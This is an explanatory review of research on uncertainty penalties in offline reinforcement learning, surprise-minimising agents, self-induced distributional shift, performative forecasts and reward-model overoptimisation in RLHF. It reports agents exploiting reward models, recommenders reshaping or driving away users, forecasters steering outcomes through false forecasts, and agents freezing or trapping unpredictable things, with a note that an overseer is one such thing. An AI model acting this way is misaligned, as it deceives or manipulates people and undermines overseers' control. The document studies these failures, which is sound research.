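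An agent can also stay upright for a long time and still score poorly. On hopper recordings from many different policies, ATAC with the negated reward stays up for 910 steps on average but scores only 48.1, against 101.5 with the true reward. Varied data contain many ways of staying upright, including some in which the hopper hardly moves forward. Li and colleagues conclude that more diverse data can make an agent worse if the reward is unreliable, although researchers usually want data to be as varied as possible.

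They propose to estimate the bias of a data set by training on the three wrong rewards and taking

best possible return / (best possible return − worst of the three returns).

For the ATAC scores above, with 100 as the best, this measure is about 12 for the partly trained hopper and 1.7 for the mixed half-cheetah recordings. The measure helps interpret benchmarks: a high score on the hopper data does not show that an algorithm is good at maximising reward, because an agent trained without any reward can also score high.

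The length effect also appears in tasks where the agent should finish quickly. Meta-World is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or pushing an object to a goal. For each of 15 tasks, Li and colleagues made 110 recordings, 10 from a working script and 100 from the same script with noise added, and tested the agents on new goals. On average, ATAC succeeds 73% of the time with the true reward, 72% with the zero reward and 71% with the negated one. Under the negated reward, a failed recording of 500 steps earns more than a quick success, so an agent that only maximized total reward would delay finishing.

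But simple imitation also succeeds 71% of the time, so the wrong-reward agents are no better than imitation on average. They clearly beat it on some tasks (92% against 58% for inserting a peg, with the negated reward) and lose to it on others (37% against 72% for picking objects out of a bin). The researchers also created part of the bias themselves by changing Meta-World so that a recording ends on success, which the algorithms treat as staying at the goal forever. In the original version, all recordings have the same length, and Li and colleagues say that such data have no positive bias in general.

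If pessimism keeps an agent within its training data, then removing dangerous states from that data should make the agent safe. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks by deleting every recorded step that incurred a safety cost and training ATAC on the rest. The agent stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks. The best specialised safety algorithm for each task, trained on the full data, did so on 7. But on the four tasks that involve driving in circles, ATAC's cost was about 3 to 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

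The same tendency can preserve flaws in the data. If the recordings come from people who treated one group worse than another, a pessimistic agent will tend to do the same, and Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the data with a different reward does not easily correct this. When the data are biased against the behaviour the user wants, even the right reward may not produce it.

### What too much caution costs

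Few studies seem to directly measure whether agents avoid uncertain states. Li and colleagues report scores and how long the robots stayed upright, but not how uncertain the agents were about the states they visited. A bandit experiment in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* comes closer because it measures what the agent chooses.

The agent has two slot machines and 100 pulls. The first machine pays out half the time, and all the training data come from it. The second may be better or worse. The researchers trained an ensemble of networks to predict the rewards, and the networks disagreed about ten times as much on the second machine as on the first. The researchers then subtracted a multiple of this disagreement from the predicted reward, so the penalty is for uncertainty about *reward*. With a large enough multiple, the agent always plays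 the first machine, even if the second would pay every time.

The agent without the penalty was trained across all the networks' predictions and could remember what had happened. It learned to try the second machine briefly and then settle on the better one. It did slightly worse than the cautious agent when the second machine was bad, but much better when that machine was good.

The researchers then scaled this approach up to simulated robots, in an algorithm called NEUBAY, and tested the effect of adding a penalty back. Here the penalty applies to disagreement about the next state and the reward, and is scaled so that a weight of 1 subtracts one point for an average recorded step. The table gives the mean scores.

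| Penalty weight | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 data sets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL, similar robots with narrower data (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, a robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, a four-legged robot in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A light penalty does not lower the score on the first set, while the heaviest cuts it by more than a quarter. In the maze, even the lightest penalty ruins performance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the penalty, since the researchers tuned the other settings without it. The agent without a penalty is also somewhat cautious, because it stops a practice run inside its learned model whenever the model's uncertainty exceeds the highest level found in the data.

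Gains on some data sets are also much larger than the averages. A penalty raises the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on the recordings of the partly trained hopper, and from 24.5 to 48.2 on those of the random hopper. These are two of the data sets in which Li and colleagues found a strong length bias. A push towards familiar states would plausibly help most where those states are good, although neither group tested this directly. Heavy penalties did harm on six of eight low-quality data sets, which fits the bandit result, because the best actions are scarce in low-quality data.

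Pessimistic agents still lead on average. The best of them scores 83.6 on the D4RL robot tasks, against 80.1 for NEUBAY. On the full set of mazes, NEUBAY scores 28.8, while a different pessimistic algorithm scores 64.9, the best among those that also learn a model of the environment. So pessimism can help, but its strength has to suit the data.

It also matters where designers put the caution. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared a penalty on the value estimate with a limit on the policy, using the same uncertainty estimates for both. Their method, deep-SPIBB, lets the agent depart from the recorded behaviour β only within a budget:

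Σ u(s, a) × |π(a|s) − β(a|s)| ≤ ε.

The sum runs over the actions a available in state s, and u is the uncertainty. The agent may change its behaviour a lot where it has good data and only a little where it does not. The value estimates include no penalty, so none spreads backwards and the agent has no extra reason to prefer familiar *states*. If the uncertainty estimates are poor, a tight budget makes the agent fall back on the recorded behaviour.

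When its training and deployment budgets were tuned separately, deep-SPIBB beat the uncertainty penalty on all ten data sets from two simple games. On Atari video games, where uncertainty is hard to estimate from images, it scored two to four times as high as imitation, while the penalised agent never matched imitation. CQL, which lowers the values of unrecorded actions without explicitly measuring uncertainty, did about as well as deep-SPIBB on Atari but much worse on the simpler of the two games. When its weight is very high, CQL also fails differently from an uncertainty penalty, falling back on the most common recorded action rather than the most familiar states.

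*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that heavy pessimism in offline training prepares agents badly for the further learning that many now do afterwards. If offline training leaves an action with almost no probability, the agent will rarely try it later, even if a few trials would show it to be good. Later training may narrow the range of actions further, since it often reweights what the agent already does and discovers little that is new. Ni and colleagues want offline training to keep uncertain but promising actions likely enough to be tried, and to give the agent a memory of recent events so that it can drop the ones that fail. They argue that a policy can stay averse to risk and still revise its decisions as evidence comes in. This is a position paper that relies on argument and earlier results.

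### Training agents to go back

A penalty discourages an agent from leaving familiar states, but it does not teach the agent what to do once it has left them. A gust of wind or a push can put a robot in a state missing from its recorded data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) points out that the usual updates involve only recorded states, so the policy is untrained in any other state.

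Some researchers therefore train agents directly to return to familiar states. *Back to the Manifold* (2022) adds a recovery policy to a robot arm that imitates human demonstrations. A network estimates how densely the demonstrations cover each region. As the arm approaches an object, the recovery policy moves it in the direction in which this density rises fastest. The arm succeeded more often at handling objects with the recovery policy than with imitation alone.

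Another method, SDC, uses offline training to teach the agent to return to familiar states. It slightly distorts a recorded state to produce an unfamiliar one, and a learned model predicts where the policy's action would lead from there. Training then pushes the policy towards actions whose predicted outcome resembles what followed the original state in the recordings.

Both methods make familiarity an explicit goal, whereas in the agents above it is a side effect of caution about value. They measure closeness to the recorded data and don't need an estimate of the agent's uncertainty about its reward. They have the same weakness as the survival instinct, because a familiar state is not necessarily a good one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* warns that plain correction of this kind can lead to suboptimal behaviour.

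## When does an agent make the world predictable instead of avoiding it?

An agent that does badly when events are unpredictable can move somewhere quiet, or it can stay and stop the disturbance. Its choice depends mostly on whether it can get away and whether it is still penalised for events it can't see. The best evidence comes from agents rewarded only for predicting what they observe. They minimise *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability their model had assigned to what they observed. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of 4.6. Surprise applies to states rather than value estimates, and it includes chance as well as epistemic uncertainty.

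### The dark room

The question first came up in theories of the mind. According to one influential theory, everything brains do serves to minimise surprise. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the obvious objection that if animals only wanted to avoid surprise, they would find a dark, silent room and never leave it.

Friston replies that surprise depends on the model. A creature that evolved to expect a varied world will find a dark room surprising and leave, even though the input there varies little, while a cave animal will stay. Thornton objects that this reply can fit any behaviour. He imagines camera robots at a football ground that all see the same blob of pink pixels. One expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. Another finds areas without texture improbable, so it wanders until it finds a tartan flag. A third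 recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. All of them minimise surprise, so the principle predicts nothing until someone specifies the model.

Sun and Firestone (2020) argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that hunger would not drive a surprise minimiser out of a dark room, because growing hunger is easy to predict. If people leave because they predict that they will leave, one can equally say that they dance because they predict that they won't stand still. Sun and Firestone think such explanations are either false or empty.

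Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark defend the theory in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) by arguing that creatures have optimistic predictions, some of them innate, and act to make them come true. A creature that predicts steady blood sugar will find food. Sun and Firestone respond in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) that people would leave even a room with a drip and a thermostat that met every bodily need. They also point out that "optimistic" means "in line with what one wants", which brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. And pessimistic predictions don't work this way. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash instead of drinking more to make the prediction come true.

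In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue instead that an agent minimising surprise over the long run must first learn about the world, so it leaves the dark room to gather information. Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues never specify how long the long run is.

A machine's designer chooses both the model and the time span, so they can build an agent with no innate expectations, reward it for low surprise, and see whether it sits in the dark.

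### An agent rewarded only for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built such an agent. At every step of an episode:

1. The agent acts and observes the new state s.
2. It receives the reward log p(s), where p is a simple probability model fitted to the states it has seen so far in this episode.
3. It adds s to its record and refits p.

The policy also receives the current parameters of p and the number of steps so far, so the agent can learn to act in ways that make *later* states more probable.

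In Tetris, blocks keep falling onto a board, and the player clears a row by filling it. p is how often each square has been full. If a square has been full 10% of the time, the agent's reward for that square is log 0.9 = −0.11 when it is empty and log 0.1 = −2.30 when it is full. The agent gets the most reward when the board looks the way it usually does. Since new blocks keep arriving, it has to clear rows to keep the board that way. After 3,000 rounds of training, it played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained on the game's real objective.

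With the same reward, agents also learned to dodge fireballs in two shooting games based on Doom. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it, whereas agents rewarded for novelty jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

Berseth and colleagues chose *unstable* environments, where a lot happens even if the agent does nothing purposeful. They compared the entropy of the visited states (roughly, how varied they are) under three policies. The entropies are comparable only within a row, and they can be negative for continuous quantities.

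| Environment | Random actions | Novelty-seeking agent | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
| TakeCover (Doom) | −5.9 | −4.7 | −13.2 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |
| River Raid (Atari) | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

In the first three games, random play leads to about as much variety as seeking novelty does, and SMiRL removes much of it. In Berzerk, SMiRL does little better than random play because not much happens unless the player acts, so an agent can get a good score without learning anything useful. In River Raid, SMiRL fails at its own objective and ends up with slightly more entropy than random play.

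The successes in Doom and Tetris also depended on preventing the agent from escaping the disturbance by losing. In the Doom games, the agent learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because a new episode put it back in a similar starting state, so Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable. In Tetris, the agent could quickly stack pieces into a single tower and lose while most of the board was still empty, so they let the episode continue after a loss.

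It also matters how far ahead the agent looks. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, and there is a safe room behind doors whose positions change every episode. The trained agent accepts more surprise early on while it searches for the doors, and has much less later. It learned this strategy only after Berseth and colleagues gave it a bonus for visiting new places, as well as for minimising surprise.

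As a rough calculation, suppose the delivery robot's drawbridge is up half the time, so each crossing has a surprise of 0.69. Wedging the bridge shut takes three unfamiliar steps with a surprise of 4 each, or 12 in total. After 18 crossings, the robot has avoided more surprise than the wedging added. If an equally short street has no bridge, the robot does better to take that street than to wedge the bridge.

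### Hiding, watching and freezing

SMiRL's agent can also avoid surprise by not looking at unpredictable things. When it can see only part of its surroundings and treats what it sees as the whole state, anything out of view adds no surprise. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows this in an environment called TwoRoom. One room is empty, and the other contains particles that move until the agent tags them, which stops them permanently. In the larger version, the agent sees a 5 by 5 area of a 15 by 15 grid with five particles. The SMiRL agent often hides in the empty room and leaves the particles moving, which is an example of the dark room problem in a trained agent.

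Rhinehart and colleagues' solution is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the whole environment. Their agent learns a model that maintains a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden state, including objects out of view. When a particle leaves the agent's view, the belief about its position spreads out. Let q be the current belief and q̄ the average of all beliefs in the episode so far. They compare four rewards:

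- Certainty is the negative entropy of q. It is high when the agent knows the current state, even if that state keeps changing.
- Niche creation is the average of log q̄ over the states that q considers possible. This is SMiRL's reward applied to beliefs, and it falls both when the agent is unsure and when things change.
- Information gain measures how far the latest observation moved the belief from what the model had predicted.
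- IC2, their main method, is niche creation plus the entropy of q. They add the entropy to encourage exploration.

The differences are easiest to see with one particle that jumps at random among four cells at every step. If each situation has lasted a long time, the rewards per step are:

| The particle is | Certainty | Niche creation | Information gain | IC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozen in a known cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
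| moving, in view | 0 | −1.39 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| moving, out of view | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 | 0 |

Information gain rewards only watching. Certainty rewards watching and freezing equally, although an agent that can't watch every particle at once still benefits from freezing some. Niche creation favours freezing a particle over either watching or ignoring it. IC2 also favours freezing over watching, but it scores ignoring a particle the same as freezing it, because the agent's belief about a particle it never looks at is also steady. The formula alone therefore doesn't stop an IC2 agent from hiding in this simple case, and the reason to think it won't hide comes from the experimental results.

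Rhinehart and colleagues tested the rewards in three environments without giving the agents any task, and ran 150 test episodes for each method. In TwoRoom, the IC2 agent finds the particles and freezes them, while the information-gain agent finds them but only watches.

The second environment is a Doom game called DefendTheCenter, in which monsters approach a player who can only turn or shoot. The IC2 agent keeps turning in one direction and reliably shoots the monsters it meets. The information-gain agent turns until a monster is close and then keeps it in the middle of its view. The niche-creation agent makes its own dark room by shooting the first monsters it sees and then turning back and forth over the cleared area, so that it sees as few monsters as possible. The certainty agent behaves similarly but kills fewer monsters.

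In the third environment, OneRoomCapture3D, a box bounces around a large room. The IC2 agent walks up to the box and freezes it. An agent rewarded for niche creation plus information gain tends to trap the box between itself and a wall, where the box keeps bouncing. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the remaining movement gives the agent extra information gain. Across the three environments, IC2 and this combined reward gave agents the most control over the moving objects.

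An agent has no reason to freeze an object that its model doesn't represent. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore train a second policy with a bonus for epistemic uncertainty, so that it seeks situations where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ. They use its experience to improve the model, which helps the main policy find things to control.

They also warn that several robots with niche-based rewards in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other, since a disabled robot is easy to predict. Near living things, and without safeguards, such an agent "may learn to trap or destroy them", unless it estimates that cooperating would avoid more uncertainty in future. No experiment tested this. The agents did shoot simulated monsters and trap a box, but in those environments stopping the moving object was almost the only way to affect it, so the results don't show what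 an agent would do if it could also cooperate with the thing it finds unpredictable.

### Would an uncertainty penalty have the same effect?

SMiRL and IC2 reduce uncertainty about states, whether or not those states matter for any task. An agent penalized for epistemic uncertainty about *value* has much less reason to freeze the particles. As in the drawbridge example, the penalty fades with enough data, even though each particle's next jump stays unpredictable. Particles that never affect the agent's reward don't add to the penalty.

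An offline agent has another reason not to freeze the particles. If nobody froze a particle in the recorded data, freezing one takes the agent outside the data's support, and pessimism discourages that.

The results carry over better to penalties on next-state uncertainty that also include randomness in the environment, because freezing a particle permanently lowers such a penalty. An agent that has learned to freeze particles, and plans far enough ahead, would have the same incentive to freeze them as the IC2 agent. This is an inference from the form of the penalty, since neither SMiRL nor IC2 uses such a penalty.

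### When people are the unpredictable part

People are often the hardest part of an agent's surroundings to predict, and that includes an overseer who may step in at any time. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, added SMiRL's reward to a controller that sets hourly electricity prices for office workers. The workers were simulated. Each day the controller announces its prices, and the workers shift their consumption to save money. The controller's reward is

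energy reward + α × SMiRL reward,

where the SMiRL reward is for hourly consumption that resembles earlier days.

With α at about 0.12, the controller with the SMiRL reward reached its best energy reward after roughly 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 for the ordinary controller. Its consumption also varied less from day to day, but both controllers ended up with the same energy reward, so the SMiRL reward brought no further savings. With α at 0.01 there was no clear benefit, and at 0.25 or above the controller settled on a worse policy than the ordinary one.

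The controller made consumption steadier partly by moving it into the hours right next to the expensive period, which created peaks there. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that these peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. They argue that the simulation is at fault for leaving out this harm, and that a better reward would fix the problem. They may be right, but the case also shows that a population can become easier to predict in a way nobody wanted. Real workers might respond less regularly than simulated ones.

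A system can have an incentive to make the world predictable even if nobody rewards it for predictability. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a system that recommends news articles and earns a score for predicting what users will click. It can improve its score by learning more about the users, but also by changing what they like or driving away the ones who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*.

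Their simplest test has two random numbers to predict, both with an average of 0, so the best honest prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step. If both variances are otherwise 1, honest predictions have an expected squared error of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number reduces the total to about 1.25, because its error on that number rises by only about 0.25 while its error on the second falls from 1 to 0.

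Ordinary training almost never produced this behaviour, because it adjusts each prediction only to reduce the error at the current step. The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to make its own problem easier ranks well, so the method copies it. With large populations, learners often failed the test, even though they were still ranked by prediction error.

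Making a learner short-sighted does not reliably prevent such failures either. In a second test, an agent could give up some reward now to get more at the next step, but its designers wanted it to care only about present reward. In 10 of 30 runs, a standard algorithm with a discount factor of 0 still gave up immediate reward most of the time, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. In their model, showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users return more often if they like the articles they see. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. This happened with or without population-based training, because the researchers had built the shift into the environment, but population-based training made it faster. Among recommenders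 with more than 60% accuracy, population-based training also caused a larger shift at the same accuracy. Below 60% it caused a smaller one, which suggests that only fairly capable learners can exploit the effect.

The proposed remedy is to rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from the changes it has made. This reduced failures in both simple tests to nearly the ordinary level. It did not noticeably reduce the shift in the news simulation, where the copies diverge and a good policy for one may be bad for another.

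### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecaster can affect outcomes by publishing a forecast. Scoring rules reward forecasters for accuracy, and the standard ones are designed so that an honest forecast gets the best expected score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that the theory behind these rules largely assumes the forecast does not affect the outcome. It traces the worry about AI forecasters to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke.

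When a forecast affects the outcome, a forecaster can get the best score with a false forecast that makes the outcome easier to predict. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability p of a bank run, and the announcement makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a run and 0 for none), and lower is better. The only accurate announcement is 50%, which has an expected error of 0.25. Announcing 100% raises the true probability to 80% and lowers the expected error to 0.20. Announcing 0% gives the same error.

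Honesty doesn't remove the problem if more than one forecast would come true. Suppose announcing a 50% chance of a bank run makes the probability 50%, and announcing 95% makes it 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected errors are 0.25 and 0.05, so the forecaster does better by announcing 95%, even if a bank run is a disaster for everyone else. As with SMiRL, the forecaster is rewarded for making the outcome predictable, whether or not the outcome is good.

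The example is a calculation, and whether a trained forecaster would find such a strategy depends on its training, as it did for Krueger and colleagues' learners. Researchers have looked for scoring schemes that remove the incentive, as in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). *Joint Scoring Rules* considers a decision maker who asks for a forecast of what would happen under each possible action, then chooses one. A single forecaster could steer that choice towards the action with the most predictable result. The paper proposes having several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one gains only what the others lose, so none of them gains when an outcome becomes easier for all of them to predict.

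## Does penalising uncertain rewards stop language models from exploiting them?

Only partly. Uncertainty penalties make a reward model harder to exploit, and in some experiments on choosing among finished answers they almost stop the exploitation. But a penalty misses any error that the uncertainty measure marks as safe, and training tends to find those errors. The uncertainty here concerns the *reward*, meaning how far a score may be from the human judgement it is supposed to predict. The next state is not in doubt, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, because adding a word to a text has only one possible result. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training with a reward model.)

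### How optimisation finds the errors

Developers use reward models in two ways. In *best-of-N selection*, they draw N answers to a question from an unchanged language model and keep the one with the highest score. In training, they adjust the language model to earn higher scores. Either way, the answers drift from what the original model would typically produce. The usual measure of this drift is the *KL divergence*, which is zero if two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ more. For best-of-N it is about log N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.2 for N = 512.

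A high score can mean that an answer is good or that the reward model overrates it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the balance shifts. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the humans and trained much smaller reward models on its verdicts. When they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score, which counted as the true reward, rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward follows

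- best-of-N: d × (α − βd)
- training: d × (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. At four times the best KL divergence, then, the whole gain is gone.

The winner's curse explains only part of this. If a score were the true reward plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves, the highest scores would tend to overestimate the true reward, but choosing answers with higher scores would still raise it on average. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that something else must cause the fall in true reward. A likely cause is that the reward model makes larger errors on answers unlike those it was trained on, which an uncertainty penalty is meant to counter.

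Even a perfect penalty could not supply information that the human judgements lack. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. To double the useful KL divergence, developers would have to roughly square the number of comparisons. The bound holds however one uses the comparisons, so in this model a penalty can prevent the fall but can't raise the ceiling. The proof assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, which is unrealistic, but the predicted dependence on M fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely.

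### Ensembles and the errors they share

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to catch the errors with an ensemble of five reward models. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The third is an uncertainty penalty. An invented example shows what each rule can catch, with λ = 0.5:

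| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bad, fools one model | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Bad, fools all five | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mean ranks both bad answers above the good one. The other two rules reject the answer that only one model overrates, but all three rules choose the answer that every model overrates.

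In Coste and colleagues' best-of-N tests, with up to 12,500 answers per question, true reward did not fall under the two cautious rules. It did fall under the mean when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, as they often are with human judges. With these labels, ensembles' final performance was up to about 75% higher than the average single reward model's. In training, the cautious rules reduced the fall but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty on KL divergence eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, which did reduce performance.

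Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five separate fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on the answers that optimisation produced, especially between models from different pretraining runs. Ensembles that combined different pretraining runs therefore worked best. In best-of-N selection, the summaries they chose beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single models.

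These figures are for the plain mean. Subtracting the standard deviation seldom improved on it, and taking the lowest score was worse overall. Much of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from averaging out errors, and penalising disagreement added little.

Training still produced answers that every member of the ensemble overrated. The assistant learned to write lists, which made up about 8% of answers in the preference data but about half of its answers after training. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims is seldom wrong. In each case the ensemble behaved much like its members. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. All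 members may extend the same pattern, such as "longer is better", well beyond the examples that supported it, in which case their agreement is not evidence that an answer is good.

More varied judges don't necessarily solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve school maths problems using the average verdict of four language models from different developers, including the one being trained. Accuracy first improved, then fell while the average verdict kept rising. The reward included no penalty for disagreement among the judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have helped.

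### Other ways to measure the uncertainty

If the problem is how uncertainty is measured, a better measure might help. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ensemble with a single network, PURM, that outputs a bell curve of possible rewards for each answer. PURM learns each curve's mean and standard deviation from ordinary comparisons between answers. It calculates how much an answer's curve overlaps with those of other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses the average overlap u as its uncertainty. The language model trains on r − λu, where r is the mean of the answer's curve.

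Sun and colleagues found that a five-model ensemble was about equally uncertain on familiar chat data and on unfamiliar material in mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese, while PURM was clearly more uncertain on the unfamiliar material. When they trained a language model against an ordinary reward model, its win rate peaked after about 600 steps and then fell. With PURM, the win rate rose for longer and reached a higher peak. The penalty therefore delayed the exploitation, but Sun and colleagues do not claim that it prevents a later decline.

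Another weakness of the overlap measure is that its formula can penalise an answer less because its mean score is higher, even when the network is no surer of that score. If every curve has a standard deviation of 1, an answer with the same mean as the others has an overlap of 1, while an answer whose mean is 3 points higher has an overlap of about 0.32 and so gets a smaller penalty. An answer that gets an extreme score by mistake would benefit in the same way, unless its curve were also wider.

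Hahami and colleagues looked for the right size of penalty instead. They imagine an adversary who may make the reward distribution worse but pays for moving it away from what the reward model believes. The resulting reward is

−β × log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where a small β means a powerful adversary. As β grows, this approaches the mean of the ensemble, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. If the rewards follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For the answer that fools one model in the table above, β = 1 gives 0.21, while the variance penalty gives −0.12, below even the lowest of the five scores. A variance penalty can thus be more pessimistic than any member of the ensemble. And with only five members, the variance itself has a typical error of about 71%. The derivation doesn't help with shared errors: if all the scores are 1, the formula also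 returns 1.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, reduce the influence of uncertain scores on training instead of subtracting a penalty from them. A common training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one of their examples, a padded answer scores 20 and pulls the average up to 9, so a concise, helpful answer that scores 8 falls below it and training discourages that answer. Their method multiplies each answer's deviation from the average by a weight between 0 and 1, which is low if the score is uncertain. Training then does little to encourage or discourage an answer whose score is very uncertain, whereas subtracting a penalty can turn a good score into a bad one. Their method should therefore create less of a preference for familiar answers. However, Pan and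 colleagues report results only on how well the reward model predicts scores, and they leave fuller tests of training to future work.

### Penalising unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, need only one reward model. Their method, *caution*, penalises an answer for being unlike the language model's usual answers:

1. Draw answers from the language model to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Nobody has to label them.
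2. Take the first layers of the reward model as a frozen target network T, and train a second network P to reproduce T's output on those answers.
3. For an answer y to a question x, measure how badly P does: α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².
4. Among N answers, choose the one with the highest r(x, y) − λα(x, y), where r is the reward model's score.

This is random network distillation with a trained target instead of a random one. With a random target, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9% at any penalty weight, compared with 81.0% when the target was the reward model's layers. P also has to copy the target imperfectly. A more elaborate version of P reproduced the target more accurately but led to worse answers being selected, because it also reproduced the target's outputs well on unfamiliar answers.

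The table gives accuracy in per cent for a small Llama model. "Peak" is the best result at any N up to 512. P was trained only on GSM8K answers, not on the harder maths problems of MATH-500 or the non-mathematical reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard.

| Selection by | GSM8K: peak | N = 512 | MATH-500: peak | N = 512 | BigBench-Hard: peak | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
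| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removes most of the damage from a large N, and combining it with the reward model scores 0.8 points higher than using the penalty alone. On the other two datasets, adding the reward model gives worse results than the penalty alone. On BigBench-Hard at N = 512, it halves the accuracy.

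### Why the most typical answer can win

Choosing answers by α alone beats the reward model on all three sets, so α must carry information about whether an answer is correct. If α measured only how unreliable a score is, choosing by it should be useless, because it would pick the answer with the most reliable score even if that score were very low.

Choosing by α also beats picking an answer at random. With N = 1, every method returns the same answer, so a single answer's accuracy on BigBench-Hard can be no higher than the lowest of the three peaks, about 17.3%. The penalty alone reaches 22.1% at N = 512.

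Formatting explains part of the penalty's advantage. The GSM8K prompt included an instruction to put the final number after a row of hash signs. Yu, Wu and Block report that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but some don't follow this format, and that the penalty filters those out. In one of their examples, the reward model ranks a long, wrong answer without the required ending first out of 1,000, and the penalty moves it to 996th. A correct, properly formatted answer rises from 976th to first. The reported accuracies don't separate better reasoning from better formatting. If a grader accepted the right number anywhere in the answer, some of the penalty's advantage might disappear.

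Another likely reason is that a model's typical answer is often sensible, while mistakes, digressions and broken outputs vary more. In that case the penalty works like the simulated hopper's survival instinct, and it helps only when typical answers are good. If a model usually makes the same mistake on some kind of question, the penalty will favour that mistake.

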